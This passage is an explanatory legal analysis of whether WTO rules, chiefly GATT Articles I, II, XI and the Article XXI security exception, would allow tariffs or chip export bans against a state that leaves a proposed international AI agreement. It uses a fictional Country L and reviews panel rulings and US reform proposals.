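# WTO law limits on trade measures against states that leave an AI agreement

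## Trade penalties for leaving an AI agreement and the WTO rules they would break

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is an intergovernmental organisation with more than 160 members, which carry on nearly all of the world's trade. Its treaties limit how members may restrict one another's trade. The main treaty for goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and became part of WTO law when the organisation opened in 1995. It commits members to keep tariffs under fixed ceilings, avoid outright bans on imports and exports, and treat one another's goods equally. A member that thinks another has broken these rules can take the dispute to a WTO panel, which rules on it first.

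Since 2023 researchers have proposed several designs for an AI agreement, a treaty in which states would limit or inspect the development of advanced AI. Some of the designs rely heavily on trade restrictions. States inside the agreement would refuse to sell AI chips to states outside it, or refuse to buy certain goods from them, and the prospect of losing that trade would give outsiders a reason to join and insiders a reason to stay. But a state that leaves the AI agreement can remain in the WTO, with all the trade rights it had before. A penalty tariff or export ban against that state would normally break GATT, and the states imposing it would need to defend it under one of GATT's exceptions.

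### Proposals that use trade against outsiders

No AI agreement is in force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals and noted that many of the initiatives governments have launched rest on voluntary commitments or broadly worded principles. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes efforts towards a binding agreement as being at a very early stage. *Why Free Trade Agreements Are the Best Bet*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, considers a global AI treaty unlikely because the United States, the European Union and China approach regulation so differently.

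An early paper, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposed the broadest use of trade. It called for an International AI Organization that would certify whole states, rather than firms or single AI projects, for meeting minimum standards of oversight. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from an uncertified state. They would block a car, for example, if its driving software came from a data centre in such a state, even if the car itself was made elsewhere. They could also stop selling specialised chips to uncertified states.

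Under one option, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to obtain certification. Usually, each state wants another to bear the cost of enforcement. Trager and colleagues think this requirement would reverse the problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the restrictions. They also cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their intended economic and social effects.

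Civil aviation was one model for the scheme. The US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out the airlines of a country that falls short of international safety standards. The analogy is stronger politically than legally, because governments left air traffic rights outside the WTO's rules. A state whose airlines are barred therefore has no WTO case, whereas trade in cars and phones is covered by GATT. Trager and colleagues recognized that trade law was an issue and added an appendix on it. Scholefield and colleagues compare the scheme with the European Union's AI Act, which keeps non-compliant AI systems off the EU market. For trade law, however, it matters that compliance with the Act depends on the AI system, wherever it comes from, while certification depends on the state, so a perfectly safe product would fail if its AI came from an uncertified state.

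Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, narrowed the restriction to AI chips. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that had not shown compliance with the safeguards of an international AI agency. A state that came back into compliance could regain access. The model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without nuclear safeguards. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed the Secure Chips Agreement as a proposed multilateral treaty.

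Belfield expects a chip ban to be effective because chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long. The ban would also leave most of the chip trade unaffected, since by Belfield's figures the banned chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips. Few countries would need to enforce it, because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. All five are WTO members, so if they enforced the ban, they would be the likely defendants in a WTO case.

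*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and sets out a full draft treaty with commentary. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

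Under Article VI of the draft, sales of AI chips between parties would be presumed approved, while sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement would be presumed denied. Other advanced chips could go to those states only with authorisation. Sales of chipmaking equipment between parties would also need special approval, because Scher and colleagues fear that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. In their commentary, they add that the restrictions could extend to renting chips through the cloud and using AI models over the internet.

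Broader trade penalties appear only in Article XII, among the steps that should normally come before the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. A state loses access to chips simply for being outside the agreement, whereas Article XII calls for credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. (Scher and colleagues also mention economic sanctions in passing as a way to bring reluctant states in.) If a state leaves and does nothing dangerous, any penalty would be for its status alone, and such penalties are much harder to defend under the WTO's exceptions, which are based on concerns such as health and security.

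### Leaving the AI agreement without leaving the WTO

Scher and colleagues would let a state withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition familiar from arms-control treaties, and would require 12 months' notice. During that period, the state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chipmaking equipment. They say the agreement "needs barriers to withdrawal" because if one state left to race for superintelligence, others could follow. They also acknowledge that punishment has limits. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite UN sanctions.

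Finke keeps the extraordinary-events clause but shortens the notice to four months. This figure is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would have time to withdraw and stay ahead. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the clause. Under the general law of treaties, a state could then normally leave only with the consent of all the other parties, unless the parties intended to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies it.

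During the twelve-month notice period, the departing state is still a party and can buy chips on a party's terms. This gives it time to stockpile a good deal, which is presumably one attraction of the surrender rule in Scher and colleagues' draft. The remaining parties can use the same months to prepare their penalties.

Once the notice period ends, the AI agreement no longer binds or protects the departing state, but the state remains a WTO member. Treaties bind a state by its consent, and withdrawing from one treaty does not withdraw its consent to others. Article 54 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw as the treaty's own provisions allow, so a departure that follows the procedure does not in itself wrong anyone. The state would lose its GATT rights only if it also left the WTO, which requires a separate written notice and takes effect six months after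 that notice. The other members have no general power to expel it, and GATT does not make a member's rights depend on whether it belongs to an unrelated treaty.

### The basic rules on trade in goods

Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of GATT, a member that gives any country a favourable tariff or border procedure for a product must give the same to the like products of every WTO member, "immediately and unconditionally". The rule covers exports as well as imports, so a member that lets its chips go freely to one country must let them go as freely to the other members. In a 2014 ruling on the European Union's ban on seal products, the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeal court, held that a member may still attach conditions to an advantage if they do not worsen the competitive chances of another member's like products. A condition that only parties to the AI agreement can meet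 would worsen those chances for the goods of a state that had left.

Free trade agreements are the main lawful exception to the most-favoured-nation rule. Partners in one may charge each other lower tariffs than they charge everybody else if the agreement covers substantially all the trade between them. States in an AI agreement could use this exception to reward one another, but not to raise tariffs against a state outside the agreement.

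Each member has also submitted a schedule that lists products and the maximum duty it has promised to charge on each. This maximum is the bound tariff, and a member that charges more breaches Article II. Many members charge less than their maximum, and the rate a member actually charges is the applied tariff. A member can renegotiate a bound tariff, usually by offering concessions on other products, but the new rate must apply to all members, so a government cannot use renegotiation to penalize one country.

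Article XI allows a member to influence trade through duties and taxes, but not to ban or cap imports from another member or exports to it. The rule also covers licensing systems and informal measures with the same effect. In 1988 a GATT panel applied it to Japanese computer chips. Japan's government had monitored its chipmakers' export prices and pressed them not to sell abroad below cost, without formally prohibiting such sales, and its licensing process had delayed some shipments by up to three months. The panel found that both the pressure and the delays were forbidden export restrictions. A presumption of denial, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, is much stronger than either. Article XIII requires a member that restricts trade in a product to restrict it similarly for all countries.

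Article XI has a few exceptions of its own, such as temporary export limits to relieve a critical shortage of essential goods at home. A government that allows chip exports to every country but one could hardly claim a shortage.

In a WTO dispute, the complaining member has to show the breach. This is usually easy with an openly announced tariff or ban, because the government's own regulation is the evidence. The defending member must then prove that an exception covers the measure. The Appellate Body settled who must prove what in 1997, in India's case against US limits on wool shirts and blouses, when it described the general exceptions as defences that the party relying on them must establish.

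Two articles could justify a trade penalty against a departing state. Article XX, the general exceptions, lists ten permitted aims, including the protection of public morals and of human, animal or plant life or health. A measure must fit one of these aims, and for morals and health the member must show that it is necessary. The measure must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph, the chapeau, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and disguised protection of home industries. Article XXI, the security exception, has no chapeau. It permits measures for a member's essential security interests in three circumstances, which concern nuclear materials, military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations. Governments have long disagreed about how much of this a panel may check. Article XXI also separately permits action under the UN Charter to maintain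 international peace and security.

GATT Articles XX and XXI do not excuse a trade measure merely because another treaty calls for it, unless that treaty is the UN Charter or one of certain commodity agreements. The states in an AI agreement therefore could not defend a tariff by citing the clause that requires it. They would have to show that the tariff meets GATT's conditions for measures that protect health, morals or security.

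### Country L and three possible penalties

Each exception can be tested on the same fictional case. Country L, a WTO member, joined an AI agreement and has now withdrawn from it after giving notice, stating its reasons and waiting out the full period. The agreement does not require a departing state to surrender its chips, so L still has its data centres. The remaining states, called the participating states, are all WTO members too and are considering three measures.

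| Measure | What the participating states would do | GATT articles it breaches |
|---|---|---|
| General tariff | Add 25 percentage points to the duty on all goods from L | I and II |
| Chip export ban | Stop all exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to L | XI, and also I and XIII |
| Product import ban | Refuse goods containing AI trained in L without certification | XI, and also I and XIII; possibly III in place of XI |

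Suppose a participating state has bound its duty on electric motors at 5% but charges 3%. The general tariff adds 25 points, so motors from L face a duty of 28%, while motors from other members still face 3%. The importer of a $1 million shipment from L pays $280,000 instead of $30,000, when the bound rate allows at most $50,000. Charging L more than other members breaches Article I, and exceeding the bound rate by 23 points breaches Article II.

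A government can commit one of these breaches without the other. If it had raised L's duty only from 3% to 5%, it would have broken the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I but not its commitment under Article II. Likewise, if the bound tariff on motors were 40%, a 28% duty on L's motors would violate only Article I. By contrast, members that joined the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 have bound their semiconductor duties at zero, so any duty they put on L's chips would exceed the bound rate.

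The chip export ban is the clearest breach of Article XI because it stops exports to a member outright. If the participating states replaced the ban with a licence that officials almost never grant, they would still breach Article XI. The ban also breaches Articles I and XIII because the participating states still export the same chips to other countries.

The product import ban falls under Article XI, but if the participating states also forbid their own manufacturers to use uncertified AI from L, they could argue that the ban is a domestic regulation enforced at the border. Under an explanatory note to GATT, such regulations fall under Article III instead, which requires a member to treat imports no less favourably than like domestic products. The note's application to rules about how or where a product was made, rather than what it is, has been controversial since the early 1990s, when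 two GATT panels refused to apply it to US rules on fishing methods for tuna. The GATT parties never adopted either report. AI in a car is part of the car, but inspecting the car would not reveal where the AI was trained. Even if the argument succeeded, the rule would still single out L by name, so the problem under Article I would remain.

The product import ban also affects countries other than L. If a manufacturer in a third country licensed a model from a company in L and built it into its machines, the ban would cover those machines too. The third country, if it is a WTO member, would then have a complaint of its own. Exporters everywhere might have to document where the AI in their goods came from, which would burden trade with countries that have no part in the dispute. Trager and colleagues discuss chain-of-custody audits, which follow a product through every step of its supply chain,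 as a suitable way to monitor products that can't be told apart by looking at them.

What L does after it leaves could go several ways, and the case has three versions.

- In version 1, L keeps every safeguard. It continues to admit inspectors, leaves its chips under monitoring and trains nothing above the agreed limit.
- In version 2, L trains AI above the agreed limit. If the limit is the 10²⁴ operations of Scher and colleagues' draft, L might use 10²⁵, ten times as much.
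- In version 3, L does the same while it is in open military confrontation with one of the participating states.

In Version 2, L is no longer a party, so the limit does not bind it, and L breaks no promise to the others by crossing it. Crossing the limit also does not prove that the resulting system is dangerous. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their threshold low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they point out that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The participating states would have to explain how L's training run threatens them.

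The breaches are the same in all three versions, because Articles I, II and XI apply regardless of the reason for a measure. A duty of 28% exceeds a ceiling of 5% whether L is behaving well or massing troops on a border. L's conduct matters only when the participating states invoke an exception, and in version 1 they can point to very little besides the withdrawal itself.

### Services, and targets outside the WTO

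GATT covers goods, so it applies when a company in L imports AI chips. If the company instead rents the same chips in a foreign data centre, or pays for access to a model over the internet, it is buying a service, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. WTO members have never agreed whether downloaded software counts as a good or a service. The WTO began mainly as an organisation for trade in goods, as Tech Policy Press notes, and its mandate over digital services is limited.

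The duties in GATS vary more by member and sector. A most-favoured-nation rule applies to services generally, apart from exemptions that members listed in advance. But a member must give foreign companies market access, and treat them as well as its own, only in the sectors listed in its schedule and on the terms set out there. Whether a participating state may shut out one of L's AI companies therefore depends partly on what that state promised about computer services. GATS has general and security exceptions that closely resemble those in GATT.

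The main duties in GATS protect the services and service suppliers of other members, so they constrain a ban on buying services from L more than a ban on serving customers there. GATS also has no general prohibition on export restrictions like the one in Article XI of GATT. A participating state that told its own cloud companies to stop renting chips to L might well break nothing in GATS, but it would breach GATT if it blocked exports of the same chips. Restricting L's cloud access is therefore legally easier than restricting its chip imports, but governments may have more reason to restrict the imports first. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips rented from a data centre in a participating state would remain under monitoring, while chips in L would be out of the inspectors' reach.

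If L were not a WTO member, it could not bring a WTO case, and the participating states could impose all three measures without having to justify them to L under GATT or GATS, though other treaties with L might still prevent this. North Korea, the only state that has invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause, is not a WTO member, so sanctions against it do not show how the WTO would treat penalties on a member that leaves a security treaty. Even if L were outside the WTO, the product import ban would carry some legal risk, because a WTO member whose factories used AI from L could complain about the exclusion of its own goods.

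## Who decides whether the security exception applies

If the participating states stop selling chips to Country L, they will almost certainly defend the ban as a security measure under Article XXI. L will reply that its departure threatens nobody. A WTO panel would first have to decide whether it may judge these claims or whether Article XXI leaves the decision to the government invoking it. The United States has long argued that the decision belongs to the government. Every WTO panel that has ruled on this has disagreed, but the WTO has adopted only one of their reports.

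### Three readings of "which it considers"

Article XXI(b) permits a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three headings:

- (i) action "relating to fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived";
- (ii) action relating to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
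- (iii) action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The dispute is over whether the words "which it considers" apply only to the word "necessary", to the security interest as well, or to everything through the end of the list.

| Reading | Who decides whether the action is necessary | Who decides what counts as an essential security interest | Who decides whether a listed circumstance exists |
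|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The member | The panel | The panel |
| Middle | The member | The member | The panel |
| Broad | The member | The member | The member |

The broad reading makes the clause fully self-judging. A member satisfies heading (iii) by declaring an emergency, which leaves a panel nothing to examine.

### How the 2019 panel reached its answer

According to the case note *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, governments went almost seventy years without using dispute settlement to resolve what the security exceptions mean. That changed after Ukraine complained in 2016 about Russian limits on cargo crossing Russia by road and rail. Russia had banned some Ukrainian goods from passing through to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, and made the rest enter from Belarus. Rather than rebut the claims one by one, Russia argued that an emergency had existed since 2014, that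 Article XXI gave it sole discretion, and that the panel should only record that Russia had invoked the exception. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel could make no findings.

In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the WTO panel rejected Russia's argument that the state invoking the security exception decides whether it applies. The panel held that it could review Russia's claim, but ruled for Russia because the conflict with Ukraine was an emergency in international relations.

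The panel first considered its own powers. An international tribunal can determine the limits of its own jurisdiction. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding lists special procedures for certain provisions, and Article XXI is not among them. A security defence therefore falls within a panel's jurisdiction like any other defence, unless the wording of Article XXI itself excludes it.

The panel conceded that the grammar allowed the broad reading but thought the structure of the clause counted against it. The opening words give members discretion, and the three headings limit that discretion to certain situations. The headings would limit nothing if each member alone decided whether its situation fell under them. Lawyers interpreting a treaty normally assume that every term has some use, and the panel could see no use for the headings on the broad reading.

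The panel then asked whether an outsider can check what the headings describe. The Appellate Body had already interpreted "relating to" in Article XX as requiring a close and genuine link between means and ends, and panels had applied that test. Whether a government acted "in time of" war depends on dates. War is a fact, and the panel treated an "emergency in international relations" as one too, while admitting that its boundaries are less clear.

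This last step is the least secure. Singapore, another third party, told the panel that judging an emergency is "inherently subjective" because governments see threats differently. It is much easier for a panel to establish when a measure began than when tension between two states became a crisis. But the standard's vagueness does not prevent a panel from applying it, since courts often apply vague standards.

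The panel also argued from GATT's purpose, which is to make trade arrangements secure and predictable. If a member could suspend its duties simply by citing security, those duties would depend on its will alone, and no other government could rely on them.

### The drafting record of 1947

The panel looked to the negotiations to confirm its reading. GATT grew out of talks on a charter for an International Trade Organization, which never came into being. In the February 1947 draft, a single list of exceptions covered public morals, health, nuclear materials, arms and emergencies. One ban on arbitrary discrimination applied to the whole list, and the words "which it considers" did not appear. In May the United States proposed moving the security items to a separate article, and in July it proposed letting each state judge what was necessary.

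Between those two proposals, the American delegation argued about how much to let each state decide for itself. Kenneth Vandevelde reconstructed the argument from the delegation's minutes in a 2017 book that the panel drew on. The War Department's representative wanted every state to have independent power to interpret the exception. One version of the text would have covered any action that a state considered both necessary and related to the listed subjects, which is almost word for word the broad reading. Opponents feared that other countries would abuse it, and one delegate would rather have abandoned the charter than include such an escape. The opponents won when the delegation voted.

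These minutes were private, and the other negotiating governments never agreed to what the Americans had told one another, so the vote is weak evidence of what the treaty means. The public record of 24 July 1947 is better evidence. In it, the Dutch delegate worried that the exception was "a very big loophole", since some peace treaties were still unsigned and the Netherlands might claim an emergency to protect Dutch farmers. The American delegate replied that a state at war must be free to determine its own security interests, but that the exception must not let countries pass off commercial measures as security. That answer fits the middle reading well, since it lets the state determine its security interests and relies on the list to prevent abuse.

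The same meeting produced the best evidence for the other side. Australia asked whether the charter's dispute procedures would cover the security article. The American delegate thought they would, but added that nobody could accuse a state acting under that article of violating the charter. A state that suffered harm could only "seek redress of some kind". This is close to the present American position, under which an injured member may ask for compensation but not for a ruling that a security measure is unlawful. However, the delegate was describing action that does fall under the article, so the answer leaves open who decides whether a particular action does.

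The negotiators also removed a clause that would have let states refer certain security questions to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. Someone defending the broad reading could cite this removal as support, though the general dispute procedures stayed in place and Australia had just received an assurance that they applied.

### The arguments from wording and sovereignty

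The most careful argument for the broad reading is grammatical. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) made it in a submission defending American steel duties against a challenge by China. USTR argued that "which it considers" governs the whole relative clause after the word "action", and that this clause runs to the end of each heading. The text has no "and" or "provided that" to mark where the member's judgment stops and a panel's begins. China objected that the headings would then make no difference. USTR replied that a treaty term can have meaning and effect even if a panel cannot review it.

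That reply deserves more credit than it usually gets, because many rules of international law bind governments that no court can reach, and a government acting honestly would still have to ask itself whether it faced an emergency. But the WTO is unusual in giving its members a right to adjudication, and drafters who meant to take that right away would probably have used clearer words. The grammar also supports USTR's reading less than USTR suggests. In ordinary English, a member "considers" an action necessary, while "taken in time of war" describes the action and is not naturally something the member considers. The WTO panel in the 2022 case on marks of origin addressed the single-clause argument in a separate section and still concluded that the listed circumstances were open to review.

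A further argument that the state itself decides comes from comparing Articles XX and XXI. Article XX uses "necessary", while Article XXI uses "which it considers necessary" and has no chapeau. The drafters first put both sets of exceptions under one standard, then deliberately loosened it for security. The ICJ relied on the same contrast in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States. Their bilateral treaty lacked GATT's "which it considers", and the Court took the omission as a sign that it could review the American measures. By implication, measures under a clause that contains those words should not be reviewable in the same way.

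The comparison shows that Article XXI gives members discretion, but not how much. The WTO panel set the ICJ case aside because the Court had been interpreting another treaty. A comparison within Article XXI is more informative. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information whose disclosure "it considers" contrary to its essential security interests, and adds no further conditions. If the drafters had wanted to give members the same freedom over trade measures, they could have left further conditions out of paragraph (b) too.

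*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a US paper addressed to the other members, adds that many later trade agreements reflect the broad reading. Some plainly do. The US–Peru trade agreement directs a panel to find that the security exception applies once a party invokes it, and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement omits GATT's list of circumstances. Omitting the list looks more like a change than a clarification, and it suggests that negotiators word the exception differently when they want it to be self-judging. The United States can still present such clauses as clarifying what GATT always meant, and the Peru text does introduce its rule as being for greater certainty.

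The sovereignty argument depends less on the text and probably influences governments most. Ministers act on intelligence they cannot show to trade lawyers in Geneva. Unlike panelists, they answer to their own voters if an attack succeeds. No government will drop a measure it believes protects its population just because three panelists disagree. For this reason, the United States calls security litigation at the WTO futile. Russia argued in 2018 that only sovereign states can declare what their relations with one another are, and that the WTO is in no position to decide whether an emergency exists.

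The panel answered that a legal question remains a legal question even when it has a political background, as the ICJ has repeatedly held. The middle reading also leaves much of the sensitive judgment to the government, including what it fears and what it needs to do about it. In the transit case, the panel established the emergency from UN General Assembly resolutions and the sanctions that other countries had imposed on Russia, without needing secret information from Moscow. Russia won even though it described the situation mostly through a hypothetical example.

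An AI case might be harder. The best evidence that L was training a dangerous system could come from intelligence services, and there might be no UN resolution to cite. Under Article XXI(a), the participating states could refuse to disclose what they knew, but they would still have to prove that a listed circumstance existed. The sovereignty argument is therefore stronger for a hidden training run than it was for a public war. It gives a panel reason to treat the evidence cautiously, but it hardly justifies ignoring the clause's list of circumstances.

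### What governments did under GATT

Under the Vienna Convention, later practice can settle what a treaty means if that practice establishes that the parties agree on the meaning. Defenders of the broad reading rely on several episodes.

In 1949 Czechoslovakia challenged American export controls. The United States was licensing exports of scarce or militarily important goods to countries in the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for Europe, while restricting access for Eastern European countries outside it. This is perhaps the closest historical parallel to the chip export ban, because a country's access to strategic goods depended partly on whether it had joined a programme. The United Kingdom declared that every country must be the judge "in the last resort" of its own security. The GATT parties rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

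In 1982, during the Falklands War, the European Communities (the forerunner of the European Union), Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina. The Communities said they needed nobody's approval, because Article XXI reflected rights that states already had. Three years later the United States imposed a full trade embargo on Nicaragua and argued that GATT had no competence to judge it. The United States accepted a panel only on condition that it not examine whether the invocation of Article XXI was valid. The panel therefore could not find the United States either in compliance with GATT or in breach of it.

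These precedents are weaker evidence than they seem that a state may decide for itself whether the exception applies. Holding a vote on Czechoslovakia's complaint in 1949 assumed that someone other than the United States could decide whether it had broken the rules. The United States defended its controls partly on the facts, with figures showing how many licences it had granted for peaceful goods. Cuba voted against Czechoslovakia because it found the complaint unsupported and the American justification sound. Pakistan thought the case called for examination under Article XXI.

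The panel's limited mandate in the Nicaragua case is ambiguous too. If Article XXI had clearly put the embargo beyond review, the United States would hardly have needed to limit the mandate, although a careful lawyer might have insisted on the limit anyway. The United States could impose it because GATT panels then required consensus, so the defendant had a veto. India argued at the time that a government must show a genuine link between its security and its trade measure, and several others called the American interpretation too sweeping.

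Governments also refused to accept some security claims. In 1951 the United States limited dairy imports under a law that described the limits as necessary for its essential security interests. Denmark saw little connection between cheese and national security. The United States conceded the breach, and the other GATT parties let the Netherlands cap its imports of American wheat flour and renewed that permission until 1959. In 1975 Sweden restricted imports of leather shoes, plastic shoes and rubber boots, arguing that it would need its own shoe industry in a war. Several governments doubted that GATT allowed this, and Sweden announced in 1977 that it would end the quotas on leather and plastic shoes. Neither episode is a clear precedent, because the United States did not defend the dairy limits under Article XXI and Sweden appealed only to the article's "spirit".

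Governments' arguments also depended on which side they were on. Nicaragua wanted GATT to judge the American embargo in 1985. But when Colombia challenged a Nicaraguan tax on Colombian goods in 2000, Nicaragua insisted that the state applying a measure should be the sole judge of it. The European Communities denied in the 1980s that a panel could interpret Article XXI, but argued in the Colombian case that a panel could look at the facts to see whether the matter really concerned security.

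The WTO panel surveyed practice up to 2017 and found no common understanding of Article XXI. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a 2024 law review article, concludes that practice since 1949 does not support reading the clause as entirely self-judging. That seems right, but the record does not establish the middle reading either. It mainly shows that governments disagreed and had little need to settle the question while a defendant could veto a panel.

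The veto disappeared in 1989. Negotiators had considered letting a panel rule first on whether a dispute was suitable for panels, but dropped the idea. In 1992 the GATT Council agreed to a panel on the European Communities' measures against Yugoslavia, with a standard mandate that did not exclude security issues, but Yugoslavia broke up before the case could proceed.

Past practice does give the broad reading some support. The 2019 panel noted that governments had mostly invoked heading (iii) in armed conflicts and acute crises, so perhaps self-restraint was enough to prevent abuse. That restraint has since become harder to rely on. In *Soaring Abuse of National Security Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*, Steil and Harding report a massive surge in national security notifications at the WTO since 2019 and regard many as cover for protectionism.

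Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, also criticise panels for checking too little, because the standard of review concentrates on when a government may act rather than on what it does. Once an emergency exists, a panel asks only whether the measure is a plausible response. On this view, the debate over who decides has drawn attention away from the equally important question of how far a government may go.

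### Which rulings carry weight

A panel report binds the parties to a dispute once the Dispute Settlement Body, which includes all WTO members, adopts it. Adoption is nearly automatic, because only a consensus against the report can stop it. But the body cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and since December 2019 the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals. A losing member can therefore block a report indefinitely by appealing.

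| Panel report | Who decides whether a listed circumstance exists | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US embargo on Nicaragua (1986) | Left open, because the mandate excluded it | Never adopted |
| Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019) | The panel | Adopted in April 2019 |
| Saudi Arabia, intellectual property (2020) | The panel, under a matching clause in another WTO treaty | Appealed, not adopted |
| US steel and aluminium duties, four reports (2022) | The panel | Appealed, not adopted |
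| US origin marks on Hong Kong goods (2022) | The panel | Appealed, not adopted |

In a 1996 case about Japanese taxes on alcohol, the Appellate Body said that adopted panel reports create legitimate expectations among WTO members and that later panels should take them into account where relevant. Unadopted reports have no legal status, though a panel may find their reasoning useful. Neither kind formally binds a panel in a new dispute.

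A panel in L's case could depart from the transit ruling but would need to explain why. It could borrow arguments from the 2022 reports but would not have to defer to them. The Appellate Body has never ruled on Article XXI. Seven panel reports in a row have supported the middle reading, so that reading is the best prediction of what a new panel would do, even though most of the seven have no settled legal status.

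### The American campaign to change the rule

The United States lost five security cases in December 2022. The WTO panel report on China's steel complaint (2022) found no war or emergency that could justify the duties. USTR responded that it would not "stand idly by" while Chinese overcapacity threatened American industry and security, according to the Reuters story *WTO rules against Donald Trump's metal tariffs* in the South China Morning Post. The Japanese case note *United States – Section 232 Steel and Aluminium Measures* (Kobayashi, 2024) describes the appeal that followed as an empty one, lodged with a court that could not hear it.

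In January 2023 the United States told other WTO members that it had been "a mistake to begin adjudicating national security at the WTO" (quoted in *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures*, 2024). It also announced a plan to overrule the panels. WTO members can collectively adopt an authoritative interpretation, a decision on what a treaty provision means that panels must follow. *Is the U.S. Going to Propose Security Exception Reforms?* (2024) describes the long wait for a U.S. text.

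The text came in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Members would declare under it that each decides for itself whether its action is necessary and whether a listed circumstance is present. If a member invoked the exception, a panel would only note that it had done so. Injured members could still seek compensation.

In April 2025 the Trump administration imposed "reciprocal" tariffs on most US trading partners, after declaring the trade deficit a national emergency. When China complained, the United States replied that the tariffs were a matter of national security, which the WTO could not review. These tariffs are very different from the wartime controls that the American delegate had described in 1947. The 2019 panel had given nearly the same example of abuse, in which a member relabels trade interests as security interests.

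In March 2026, before a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, the United States again asked for an interpretation under which panels would only note that a member had invoked the exception. The Trump and Biden administrations agree on who decides, but the newer text omits the earlier offer of compensation. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) compares the two texts and examines whether that offer still stands.

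The proposal is unlikely to succeed. An authoritative interpretation needs the votes of three-quarters of the members, or 125 out of 166, and the WTO prefers to decide by consensus. According to *Arrested Norm Development*, members have not adopted one in the organisation's thirty years. Naidu (2026), in *MC14 in Yaoundé*, reports that China and the African Group wanted stricter control of security measures, while the United Kingdom sought a solution that would satisfy everyone. The Centre for European Reform (2026) reports that the conference could not even create a process for discussing trade and security.

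### Country L under each reading

On the broad reading, L's case would be over in all three versions as soon as the participating states invoked Article XXI. The 25-point tariff on all of L's goods would be as safe as the chip export ban, because no panel could ask what a duty on L's furniture had to do with AI. That reading would suit an AI agreement that relied on heavy penalties for leaving.

On the middle reading, which a panel would probably follow, the participating states would name the security interest themselves, perhaps protecting their populations from an AI system that nobody could control. They would also judge whether a tariff or a ban was necessary. But the panel would decide whether an emergency existed, or whether the chips counted as military supplies. In version 1, where L keeps every safeguard, the participating states would have to argue that the withdrawal alone was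 an emergency. In version 2 they could point to the 10²⁵-operation training run, and in version 3 to a military confrontation that the panel could verify much as an earlier panel did for Russia and Ukraine.

Under the narrow reading, the panel could also ask whether the interest was really one of essential security. If the participating states mainly wanted to deter others from following L out of the agreement, a panel might decide that they were protecting a treaty rather than their territory or people. That finding would be harder to reach under the middle reading, because a panel would overrule a government's account of its own interests only if the government had acted in bad faith.

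The participating states might not agree on which reading of the exception to defend. In the transit case, the United States argued that the panel could not make any findings, Japan favoured giving members wide discretion to identify their security interests, and the European Union thought panels should interpret what "essential security interests" means. Belfield's chip ban would depend on the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which is an EU member. If they were defendants in a dispute, they might still take a common position, as governments have before.

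They would also have to consider that L could use the same argument. If L supplied a mineral that chipmakers needed, it could cut off exports and declare an emergency of its own, and on the broad reading no panel could question that either.

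## Whether leaving an AI agreement creates an emergency in international relations

If the participating states defend their penalties as a response to an emergency, a panel would probably check whether there was one. GATT does not define an "emergency in international relations", but WTO panels have ruled on whether four situations qualified. They found an emergency in Russia's conflict with Ukraine and in Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar, but not in a worldwide glut of steel or in China's tightening control over Hong Kong. None of the four was a withdrawal from a treaty, though the situation with Ukraine was fairly close to one.

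### How the 2019 panel defined an emergency

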